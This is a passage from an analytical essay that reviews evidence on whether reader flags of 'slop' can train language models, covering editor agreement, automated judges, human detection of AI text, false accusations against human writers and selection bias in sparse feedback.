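The editors seem to have agreed much more about where the faults were. For each pair, Shaib and colleagues calculated the share of one editor's highlighted words that the other had also highlighted, regardless of the codes they used. The shares ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. Readers may see the same faults and differ only on whether a text has enough of them to be slop.

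The overlap score has no correction for chance, so it doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose one editor highlights 20 words of a 100-word paragraph and another highlights 70. Even if both choose at random, about 14 of the first editor's 20 words will also be highlighted by the second, an overlap of 0.70. The actual editors also highlighted at very different rates. In an average news article, editor 3 highlighted more than 12 passages and editor 2 fewer than four.

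Text that neither editor highlighted also raises the score. The researchers scored articles paragraph by paragraph, and a pair of editors gets 1.0 for any paragraph that neither highlighted. If two editors each object to three paragraphs in a 20-paragraph article, but never to the same one, the six disputed paragraphs score zero and the other 14 score 1.0. The average is 0.70, even though the editors share no objections. Editors 1 and 2 highlighted the least, and they had both the highest overlap, 0.80, and the lowest kappa. Unhighlighted paragraphs may well account for much of this pattern.

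In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), three professional writers edited the same 50 paragraphs of AI prose, and their edits overlapped by 0.57 on average. Even when they objected to the same words, their reasons could differ. Two of them marked a line about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", one as a cliché and the other as redundant. Both descriptions are fair, and both writers wanted the phrase gone, so the difference hardly matters for some purposes. Marked passages may be useful for building training labels, but the overlap scores are weak evidence that readers agree.

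### Automated judges

If a program could reproduce the editors' verdicts, a developer could do without most of the flags. Shaib and colleagues tried several kinds.

The simplest method was a formula that combined standard text measurements, such as length, repetition, reading difficulty and the share of opinionated words. They scored it by how often its slop picks were right as it made more of them. The formula scored 0.52 on the news articles and 0.55 on the short answers, clearly better than the 0.25 and 0.27 expected from guessing but well below a perfect score of 1. Relevance, coherence and tone all helped to predict slop in news, but none of them has a reliable automatic measure.

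The researchers then gave three language models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, the same definitions and examples that the editors had. The models' kappas with the human labels were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03. The models labeled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors. When GPT-5 labeled a text as slop, the human label matched 38% of the time, hardly better than for a text picked at random. It also missed 88% of the texts that the editors had labeled as slop.

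These results are limited evidence about the models because the editors barely agreed with one another, so no judge could have agreed closely with all of them. GPT-5's kappa of 0.01 is the same as the kappa between editors 2 and 3. The low rate of slop verdicts is a separate problem, and it depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it found low density in every text and bias in 91% of them, while the human rates were 32% and 14%. A developer could get very different slop rates from such a judge by rewording the prompt.

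Finding the faulty passages was no easier for GPT-5. About 14% of what it highlighted matched the editors' highlights, and it found about 11% of what they had highlighted. Showing it five worked examples made little difference. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on human annotations did better but was still poor, at 33% and 22%.

They also tested a reward model built to judge prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained it for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* on paragraphs edited by professional writers, using the writers' quality scores and assuming that the edited version was better. On a benchmark of 4,729 writing comparisons, it picked the preferred text 74% of the time, while leading general-purpose models did little better than chance. Its scores correlated only weakly with the slop verdicts, at 0.25 for news and 0.15 for short answers. They correlated better with the number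 of marked faults in news articles, at 0.48. A model can apparently learn something about faults in prose without learning to predict when an editor will call the whole text slop.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) defines slop in scientific papers as a set of specific recurring defects and measures them automatically. Its scores follow human reviewers' ratings more closely than scores from AI-text detectors or automated reviewers do. Defects are easier to specify in scientific papers than in personal posts because papers have firm conventions.

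### Agreement in other studies of writing

Expert readers disagree about slop, as they do about many other things. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published agreement scores for many kinds of judgment. Scientists reviewing the same manuscript had an average kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies. Seven experts rating the quality of arguments scored no higher than 0.22 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Professional joke writers agreed more about how funny jokes were, with a score of 0.40.

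Readers agree more when the question is narrow. In the same collection, experts agreed at above 0.7 on what kind of unreliable narrator a story has. In *SlopShape* (2026), two people answered specific questions about the features of commercial web posts and reached a kappa of 0.94, although they covered only 12 posts and both had ties to the company involved. Raters of Hindi texts in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) agreed at 0.78 on whether the facts were right and at 0.54 on whether a person or a machine had written the text. Even 0.54 is far above the slop study's kappas for the overall verdict. If this holds for other languages, readers may agree more easily on whether a machine wrote a text than on how good it is, which would be a problem for developers who need judgments of quality.

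The one good counterexample is *RAVEL* (2026), in which 36 people with training in writing scored texts by language models, with two raters per text, and reached a kappa of 0.71. One likely reason is that each rater scored a set of nine responses to the same instruction and could compare them. The texts may also have differed more in quality, and raters easily agree that a fluent essay is better than a broken one.

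In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean-language essays, all three readers gave the student essays a lower average total score than every language model's essays. But they ranked the models differently, and they agreed less about natural phrasing and creativity than about the total. This could become a problem during training. As a model improves, its answers to a prompt tend to become more alike in quality, so the developer needs readers to judge the small differences on which they agree least.

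### What more raters can do

A noisy judgment can still be useful if enough people make it. If readers share even a slight tendency to dislike the same texts, averaging many verdicts preserves the shared part while individual quirks cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rater, roughly the part of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between texts that all raters perceive. For yes/no verdicts, kappa is a reasonable stand-in. Suppose *r* is 0.05, slightly above the average in the slop study. With 50 raters the formula gives

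50 × 0.05 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) = 2.5 / 3.45 = 0.72

That is respectable for a judgment about writing. Ten raters would reach a reliability of only 0.34, and reaching 0.80 would take 76. Far fewer are needed when each rater is more reliable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), one annotator's grades had a reliability of 0.57 and a panel's average reached 0.80, which the formula predicts for a panel of three.

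The calculation is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* is 0.01 instead of 0.05, a developer needs about 255 raters to reach 0.72. If it is zero, no number of raters is enough, and the editors' results don't exclude zero. The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, and averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

The 50 raters in the example include those who decided the text was fine. A count of 50 flags leaves those people out, so it could come from 60 readers or 60,000. Popular posts on a social network easily get enough readers, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one, the person who asked. To get 50 verdicts on an answer, a developer would have to recruit readers, which gives up the low cost that made flags attractive. The alternative is to train a reward model on single verdicts about many similar answers, so that its scores average over them.

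Adding more raters also doesn't settle whose standard the average reflects. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed people pairs of short literary excerpts imitating the same well-known author, one by a trained writer and one by a language model, without revealing which was which. Some readers were writers from leading graduate programmes in creative writing, and others were college graduates with no such training. Agreement on which excerpt was better written was higher among the trained readers (kappa 0.41) than among the general readers (0.08).

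Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average verdict has a reliability of about 0.68 for the trained readers and 0.62 for the general readers, whose larger number nearly makes up for their greater disagreement. But when the models worked only from instructions and sample passages, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers tended to prefer the AI ones. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges mostly gave flow, organization and clarity as their reasons, and often said that a piece was easier to follow. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and imagery.

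The gap between general readers and trained writers narrowed when the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, and both groups then preferred the AI excerpts. Before that training, a developer who added more general readers to offset noisy verdicts would have rewarded the excerpts that trained writers rejected.

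## Human work mistaken for AI output

In May 2026, a short-story writer was accused of using AI to write a story. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published it, asked the AI model Claude whether AI had written the story and was widely mocked for doing so. The accusation did not hold up, and the story went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) recount in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*.

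Flagging a text as slop can amount to accusing its writer of using AI, and it takes one click. The proposal's third premise is that readers respond to the words on the page, regardless of who they think wrote them. That premise fails if readers guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text, often guess wrong, and let the guess affect their opinion of the writing.

### How often readers guess right

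Most people do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine wrote something. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Of the 24 accuracy figures for text, only two had a 95% confidence interval entirely above 50%. One came from Hungarian readers, who were right about 66% of short narratives. The other came from text conversations, in which participants were right about their partner 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time without the warning.

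This tally slightly understates how well people detect AI text, because Ramos based each interval on the number of raters and ignored how many texts each of them judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Under Ramos's method, a study with two raters can't meet the threshold, however accurate they are. Still, many of the other results are close to 50%. Consumers correctly judged 53% of restaurant reviews, and experienced surgeons 54% of manuscripts in their own field.

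Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) reach a similar conclusion about news articles in *Can Humans Tell?*, but their study deserves less weight than its size suggests. Their 1,054 participants rated each text on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average rating was nearly the same for AI and human text. However, about 98% of the items were AI-made. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing. The reported counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would have made more than 5,000 judgments. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024.

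Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of the risk to authors. Suppose half the texts in a test are human. A reader who calls every text AI will be right half the time, the same as a reader who calls every text human, but will wrongly accuse every human author. The risk to an honest author depends on the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that readers call AI.

The rate at which readers mistake human work for AI output varies widely between studies. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters judged 30 human-written texts and called five purely human, 12 a mixture and 13 AI. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers mistook six of 160 human answers for a chatbot's and 48 of 160 chatbot answers for a human's. Medical and humanities experts also did well in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated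 Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, but they had two texts of different authorship to compare. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has only one. A platform therefore can't assume that a false-positive rate from the literature holds for its own members.

### Readers who use AI to write

Some readers are very good at telling human writing from AI output. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) describes five of them.

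The researchers collected 150 nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications. For each one, they had a language model write a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60, half human and half AI. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. The AI articles in the third were written by GPT-4o and then paraphrased. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles in the last two batches, and for the fifth it was told to avoid the signs that the readers had been using to spot AI text.

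The readers were freelancers and native English speakers who earned $2 per article. They labeled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence, highlighted the clues they used and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. Nobody told them which answers were right.

Five people judged the first batch. Four of them didn't use language models, or didn't use them for writing, and performed close to chance. The fifth edited AI text every day and was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background. These five experts judged all the batches.

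| Reader | AI articles caught | Human articles called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five experts | 99.3% | 0% |
| Average of four nonexperts, first batch only | 56.7% | about 52% |

The majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, labeling an article by o1-pro as human-written. It labeled none of the 150 human-written articles as AI. Of the automatic detectors tested, only a version of Pangram caught as many AI articles, and it also labeled some human-written articles as AI.

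The vote did so much better than the individual experts partly because they looked for different things, so their mistakes tended not to coincide. One noticed that models kept naming people Emily and Sarah, another looked for quotations that all sounded alike, and a third considered whether an article had a reason to exist. Individually, they could be badly wrong. Expert 2 mislabeled 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-generated. Expert 3 caught every Claude article but only 17% of the o1-pro articles, and none of the o1-pro articles written with instructions to evade detection. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used plenty of both.

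Nonexperts relied on worse clues. They took unusual or "fancy" words as signs of AI, while the experts knew which words models overused. They attributed neutral writing to AI, and they thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically, when the opposite is true. They were nearly as confident as the experts, at 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4, so asking flaggers how sure they are would do little to separate the two groups.

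Five people are a small sample, and the researchers recruited them because they resembled a reader who had already done well. The study shows that such readers exist, but not how common they are among a website's members. The models are also old by now, and Expert 3's collapse in performance shows how quickly a reader's rules can go out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. The result could go either way, since frequent users may have learned the new models' habits or those habits may have become harder to see.

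The experts' success contrasts with the copy-editors' results in the slop study by Shaib and colleagues. The copy-editors read articles of the same sort, written by the same three models, but hardly agreed about which were slop. Experienced readers can apparently be nearly unanimous about what wrote a text but agree much less about whether it is bad.

### A forum that hunts for fakes

Evidence about voluntary guesses is better for images and video than for text. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studies r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members decide together whether an image or video is real. Members choose to take part, as flaggers do, and the forum later records the right answer for some posts. Many of the clues they use, such as fingers, shadows and lip movements, have no counterpart in an essay, so the forum's accuracy is not direct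 evidence about text.

A member who knows whether an item is AI or real can post it as a challenge. Twelve hours later, a bot summarizes the comments in a score from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI). The bot also asks the poster for the answer and publishes it. Elmas had both a score and an answer for 285 posts, 119 AI and 166 real.

If a score above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "AI", the community was right about 72.3% of the posts. Calling every post "real" would have been right about 58% of the time. The community mistook real posts for AI more often than the reverse. It called 55 real posts AI (33% of the real ones) and missed 24 AI posts (20% of the AI ones).

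Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. The community also became more likely to identify AI items correctly, at a similar pace, so the two trends roughly cancelled out. Elmas describes declining accuracy in the introduction, but the statistical test showed no significant decline. Members seem to have become more willing to call everything AI, perhaps because the community's norms were shifting, without getting better or worse at telling real items from AI ones.

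About 70% of the comments that gave reasons pointed to something visible in the item, and only 4% traced its source, for example with a reverse image search. The forum's rules against giving away the answer probably discouraged such searches. The posts may also be harder to judge than average, since people like to set challenges that fool others. Only 37% of the people who posted challenges supplied an answer.

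### What a flag is worth when AI text is rare

A flag's reliability depends on the readers' error rates and on how much of the material is AI-generated. At the forum's rates, readers would catch 80% of the AI items in a set of 1,000 and wrongly flag 33% of the human ones.

If 400 of 1,000 items are AI-written, readers flag 320 of them and 198 of the 600 human-written ones. Of those 518 flags, 62% are correct.

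If only 100 of the 1,000 items are AI-written, the same readers, with the same skill, flag 80 of those and 297 of the 900 human ones. Only 80 of the 377 flags, or 21%, are then correct, and the other 79% fall on human work.

In general, if readers catch a share *c* of the AI items and wrongly flag a share *f* of the human ones, and a share *b* of all items is AI, then

share of flags that are right = c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

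The table applies the formula to the forum and to the readers in the study by Russell and colleagues. The expert rates are averages for a single expert over all five batches.

| Readers | AI items caught | Human items flagged | Flags right if 40% is AI | Flags right if 10% is AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/RealOrAI (images and video) | 80% | 33% | 62% | 21% |
| Nonexperts (articles) | 57% | 52% | 42% | 11% |
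| One expert (articles) | 87% | 5.6% | 91% | 63% |

The nonexperts' flags are right about as often as flags placed at random, which would be right 40% of the time if 40% of the texts were AI-written and 10% of the time if 10% were. When AI text is rare, even a single expert is wrong in more than a third of accusations.

LinkedIn's long posts are closer to the 40% case, if Pangram's estimate of 41% is right. A flag there is more likely to be correct than in the 10% case, but with the forum's error rate, a third of the people who write their own posts would be flagged in either case. The calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when the amount of AI material changes. Readers who see less of it may grow less suspicious, which would make the 10% case somewhat better than the table shows.

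### Accusations in book reviews

Few studies look at what readers say unprompted about suspected AI text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each review alleged that AI had written the book. It picked out 38 reviews (4.4%), but a closer reading showed that two of them made no such claim.

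Two of the accusations can't be true because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer complained in 2024 that most of a book from 2018 was AI-generated, and another wrote in 2025 that a book from 2019 read as though its author had copied it from ChatGPT. These reviewers disliked the writing and attributed it to AI. Two cases aren't enough to tell how common this is, and most false accusations against newer books couldn't be identified by publication date.

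Reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content were also more likely to blame AI when the book was about AI (13.0% of such reviews) than when it was about gardening, self-help or American history (4.4%). Prejudice may not explain the whole gap, since books about AI may contain more AI text. But someone who writes a shallow book about AI without using it probably faces more suspicion than someone who writes an equally shallow book about gardening.

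Dibia distinguishes isolated suspicion, where one reviewer uses "AI-generated" as a general insult, from corroborated suspicion, where several reviewers of one book independently cite concrete evidence. Seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no evidence. Some of the others pointed to an author who didn't seem to exist or to pictures with telltale errors. Eight books drew two or more accusations, and reviewers of four of these books gave such concrete evidence.

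The number of accusations alone isn't enough to show that AI wrote a book. One guide to a computer security certificate, from an established publisher, drew four accusations, but none cited an invented author or visible AI output. Such guides are formulaic because they follow the published exam objectives, and the four readers may have mistaken that formula for a sign of AI writing. A rule requiring both several accusers and concrete evidence would not have flagged this book, but would still have flagged two of the gardening titles.

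This makes corroboration a sensible but unproven filter. Dibia doesn't claim to know which books AI wrote, so nobody can say how often the corroborated accusations were right. Reviewers can also read earlier reviews before writing their own, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. And a LinkedIn flag contains no evidence to examine.

### Writers whom detection software accuses

False accusations fall on some people more than others, which makes them more damaging. Most of the evidence for this unevenness comes from studies of detection software, which can make mistakes that people don't.

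The best-known result is in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Seven detectors labeled an average of 61% of 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, as AI-generated. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low *perplexity*, meaning that a language model could easily predict their wording. People with a limited English vocabulary tend to write predictable sentences, as language models do.

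Later work suggests that the problem depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to an editing service. False-positive rates on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing by a native speaker, which did not change the content, lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

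The best current software hardly ever flags human writing as AI. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram, tested such software on 9,687 human-written English documents. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, while each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. These rates are too low for there to be a large bias within the texts tested, but there could still be one against a small group that the tests barely covered. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports no bias against non-native writers, but Emi and Spero, who wrote it, are Pangram researchers and were assessing their own product.

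False-positive rates also depend on how people use the detection software. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) confirms low rates for two commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. The rate for one of them, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as AI use and accepted less certain verdicts.

Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a now-obsolete detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums, or 1.7% and 1.2% after the researchers cut every post to 300 words. The difference is statistically reliable but small, at four or five posts in a thousand, and the researchers could only infer from the forum who was autistic.

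### Writers whom people suspect

There is much less evidence about human readers, and for autistic writers it consists of individual stories. Chambers and Kelley mention a professor falsely accused of using AI for emails, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had drawn a similar accusation. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. The rate among Black teenagers was twice that among white and Latino teenagers. Any of the accusations in the survey could have come from a teacher's suspicion or an AI detector's output, so the survey can't show which of the two is biased.

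The closest thing to a direct test is *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024). Participants read press releases attributed to fictional freelance marketers, whose names and photographs the researchers varied to suggest different genders, races or nationalities. Participants then said whether they suspected the writer of using AI and whether they would hire the writer. The researchers expected readers to suspect men more than women, and writers with East Asian names more than writers with names like Brett Larsen. They found some evidence that suspicion varied with the writer's apparent gender and nationality, but no sign that the groups received different quality ratings or hiring recommendations.

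This evidence is mixed, but it bears directly on the third premise. LinkedIn shows a name and photograph above every post, and if these can change how suspicious a reader is, the reader isn't judging the text alone.

The cues readers use to identify AI text are another reason to expect uneven harm. In the study by Russell and colleagues, nonexperts suspected neutral writing and fancy words, while experts treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI. Many non-native speakers learn to write careful, neutral English, and clinicians associate formality with autistic language. Some of the Amazon reviewers in Dibia's study instead took grammar mistakes as a sign of AI. One thought that a book was "either AI slop, poorly edited, or English is not the writer's first language". Non-native writers may therefore look suspicious to some readers for making mistakes and to others for correcting them. The harm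 is likely, but no study has yet measured how often either happens on a site with a slop button.

### What an AI label does to a rating

Readers who believe that a machine wrote a text tend to rate it lower. Dibia summarizes several experiments that held the work constant. In one, readers preferred news articles labeled human-written to identical articles labeled computer-written, even though computer-written articles scored higher on credibility when readers didn't know the source. In another, 565 people rated the same paintings lower on beauty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. In 13 further experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, whether or not people had already suspected it.

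*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* allows a rough estimate of how much authorship labels reduce empathy for AI stories relative to human ones. Without labels, participants' empathy averaged 3.83 for stories from a ChatGPT-written collection and 4.01 for human stories. With labels, the averages were 3.61 and 4.10, so the gap grew from 0.18 to 0.49. In a second comparison, ChatGPT wrote each story to match one that the participant had told. Those stories scored 0.34 higher than the human ones without labels and a statistically insignificant 0.09 higher with them. Labels therefore shifted both comparisons against AI by roughly 0.3 points. Because the labels were true and the stories varied, this is a less strict test than swapping labels on one text, but the effect is in the same direction.

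Suspecting that a text is AI-made may affect readers' judgment in the same way as seeing it labeled as AI. In experiments by Kadoma and colleagues, participants gave lower ratings to writing they suspected was AI-made, whichever group the freelancer appeared to belong to. People may also suspect AI because they find a press release poor, and both effects probably occur.

The effect matters less for chatbot ratings than for flags on a social network. Chatbot users know that a model wrote every answer. If that knowledge lowers every rating by the same amount, it doesn't change the difference between two answers' ratings, which is all a developer uses to compare them. On a social network, readers suspect some authors and trust others, so the penalty varies from post to post. A reward model trained on those flags could learn to penalize whatever wording the suspected authors share.

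### When a mistaken flag still marks bad writing

A developer who cares about quality may not mind when people mistake human work for AI output. If people call writing AI-generated because it is empty or repetitive, their flags still mark a fault that training should remove, and being wrong about who wrote it does no harm. The reader who accused a 2018 book of being AI-generated, for example, may have been reacting to prose that really was bad.

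Dibia's reviews give this reply some support. Compared with other critical reviewers, those who alleged AI authorship complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation, and less about matters such as misleading titles. But the same person made the allegation and judged the quality, and someone who had already decided that a chatbot wrote the book would be inclined to find it shallow, as the experiments with labels show. Proper support would require a judgment of quality from someone who doesn't know about the accusation.

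Researchers could use old texts to test whether false accusations of AI authorship still pick out poor writing. If readers flagged 200 of 1,000 posts from 2018, every flag would be wrong about provenance. A panel of editors would then judge all 1,000 posts without seeing the flags. The panel would need to be large because individual editors agree so little. If it found 60% of the flagged posts poor (120 of 200), compared with 30% of the others (240 of 800), the flags would still be useful for training a model to write better.

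The reply could hold on average and still fail for one group. Suppose non-native speakers wrote 100 of 200 flagged posts and native speakers wrote the rest. The panel finds 30 of the non-native speakers' posts poor, the same rate as among unflagged posts, and 90 of the native speakers' posts. A flag would then be excellent evidence of bad writing in a native speaker's post but no evidence of it in a non-native speaker's. A model trained on the whole set would learn to avoid both padding and the style of a careful second-language writer.

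The reply therefore holds when the features that make readers suspect AI are themselves faults, such as repetition or an empty conclusion, but not when readers react to a word like "delve", correct grammar or the author's name. In several of the studies that Ramos reviewed, evaluators thought the AI-written application statements and manuscripts were better than the human ones, so a reader who flags whatever resembles AI may even be flagging the more polished work.

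The reply also doesn't apply when a developer wants to filter AI text out of training data. For that purpose, ordinary readers' error rates make their flags a poor substitute for good detection software. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents with the model GPT-6.1 Sol at $27. The reply also doesn't help a LinkedIn author who wrote every word of a tedious post and then receives a notice about "heavy use of AI".

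## Who flags and how communities shape the label

Most readers who think a post is slop scroll past it, so the number of flags on a post depends on who saw it and who bothered to report it, as well as on how it reads. The proposal's fourth premise is that flaggers have roughly the same standards as the people who will read a model's answers. Evidence from other feedback systems gives this little support. On Wikipedia, where editors have tagged thousands of pages as AI-generated, three people placed most of the tags.

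### Why equally bad posts get different counts

For one reader and one post, the chance of a flag is a product of three chances:

P(flag) = P(sees the post) × P(judges it slop, having seen it) × P(reports it, having judged it slop)

A developer wants to know the middle factor but observes only the flags. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, used a similar formula for clicks on recommended items, in which the chance of a click is the chance that the user was shown the item multiplied by the chance that it suits them. A popular item can therefore collect more clicks than a better one that few people saw.

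Suppose two posts are equally padded. 30% of each post's readers would judge it slop, and one in 100 of those would report it. If 50,000 people see the first post and 500 see the second, the expected counts are 150 and 1.5 flags. The second post has about a 22% chance of getting no flags. A classifier trained on raw counts would treat the first post as a hundred times worse.

Dividing flags by views solves this problem, since both posts have a rate of 0.3%, but it doesn't help when readers are more willing to report one post than another. If an equally padded post also boasts about laying people off, five in 100 of the readers who judge it slop might report it, and its rate would be 1.5%.

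Who sees a post also depends on earlier judgments of slop. LinkedIn limits the spread of posts that its classifier marks as slop, so those posts reach fewer people who might flag them. Members also probably see less from authors they have flagged, so an author's audience may gradually lose the people most likely to flag the next post. The flag rate would then fall even if the writing stayed the same.

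### Unflagged posts

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) uses the term "silent bystanders" for people who see a violation and don't report it. Their silence leaves the developer with a problem called learning from positive and unlabeled data, in which some training examples are labeled as having a property but none are labeled as lacking it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that an unlabeled example may lack the property, or may have it but never have been labeled.

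The simplest approach is to treat every unflagged post as good. If 300 of 1,000 posts are slop and readers flag 30 of them, then 270 of the classifier's 970 "good" examples, more than a quarter, are slop.

The harm from this depends on which slop posts readers flag. In this example they flag 10% of them, a share Bekker and Davis call the *label frequency*. If every slop post has the same 10% chance of a flag, the classifier's estimates will be too low but in the right order. Readers would flag 6% of posts in a category that is 60% slop and 2% in a category that is 20% slop. Dividing both rates by the label frequency gives the true figures.

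Ranking posts by flag rate can give the wrong order if readers flag slop more often in some kinds of post than in others. Suppose 30% of motivational posts are slop and readers flag 10% of those, while 60% of technical tutorials are slop but readers flag only 2% of those, because few feel sure enough to complain. The flag rates are then 3% and 1.2%, and a classifier trained on them would wrongly treat tutorials as less likely to be slop. Bekker and Davis describe a similar bias in medical records, where a disease with few symptoms often goes undiagnosed. Readers may be least likely to flag slop that is polished but empty, which is also the kind a language model is most likely to produce.

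Flags alone can't show how much slop a site contains. A 3% flag rate could mean that 30% of posts are slop and readers report a tenth of them, or that 3% are slop and readers report every one. Methods for this kind of data also generally assume that every flag is correct, but readers sometimes flag posts by mistake.

Reward models have the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers training on actions such as copying a chatbot's answer. Users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good conversational reply, so a reward model that treated uncopied answers as bad would learn to penalize conversational replies. Slop flags lead to the opposite error, because a developer who treats unflagged answers as good will reward answers that users disliked but didn't report. Statistical corrections exist, but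 they require some knowledge of how willingness to report varies.

### How few people report

Chatbot users rarely use the feedback buttons. *UXBench* (2026) counted 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants, or 0.16%. In the same sessions, users complained in words 199 times, about three times the number of dislikes. They also repeated a request 10,337 times, though people repeat requests for many reasons. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of a coding assistant gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns.

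Social media users also rarely give negative feedback. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29% of users reported a video, or asked the app not to recommend one, at least once. Of those users, 96% did so for fewer than one in 100 of the videos they saw. The option took several taps to reach, and LinkedIn's button is also inside a menu.

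In the Kuaishou data, about 9% of the users who gave negative feedback reported a video they had not reported on an earlier viewing. They watched these videos for an average of half a second the first time and almost 11 seconds the second time. A developer who counted the first viewing as complaint-free would treat a skipped video as acceptable.

### How flaggers differ from other readers

A small sample of readers is a problem mainly when those readers are atypical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that people who rate a chatbot's answers tend to be delighted or, more often, annoyed. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied. If 0.5% of the satisfied users and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click a button, the developer receives 40 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. About 29% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users are satisfied.

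Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. The 83% figure depends on the correction being right. In their simulations, where they knew the true quality, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A developer could still use raw feedback to compare two models if satisfied users responded at the same rate for both models and dissatisfied users did too.

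Whether people report a text can also depend on whose side it attacks. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments in which Americans read mock comments under a news story and flagged any they would normally report. Some comments were abusive, including calls for violence, and others were mildly critical. The researchers wrote them so that they could target either side of a dispute, such as Democrats or Republicans.

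Participants flagged about half of the abuse. Their odds of flagging it were 17% to 63% higher when it targeted their own side. In one of the experiments on abortion, they flagged 65% of the abuse aimed at their own side and 54% of equivalent abuse aimed at the other. In the experiment on party politics, however, Republicans showed this bias but Democrats didn't.

These experiments were about abuse, which may provoke more loyalty than slop does. But a reader who disagrees with a post about remote work might find it emptier than a supporter would, and be quicker to report it. Nobody appears to have tested this for slop.

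### When a few people do most of the rating

Flags can also come mainly from a few very active people. One example is Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. An algorithm shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

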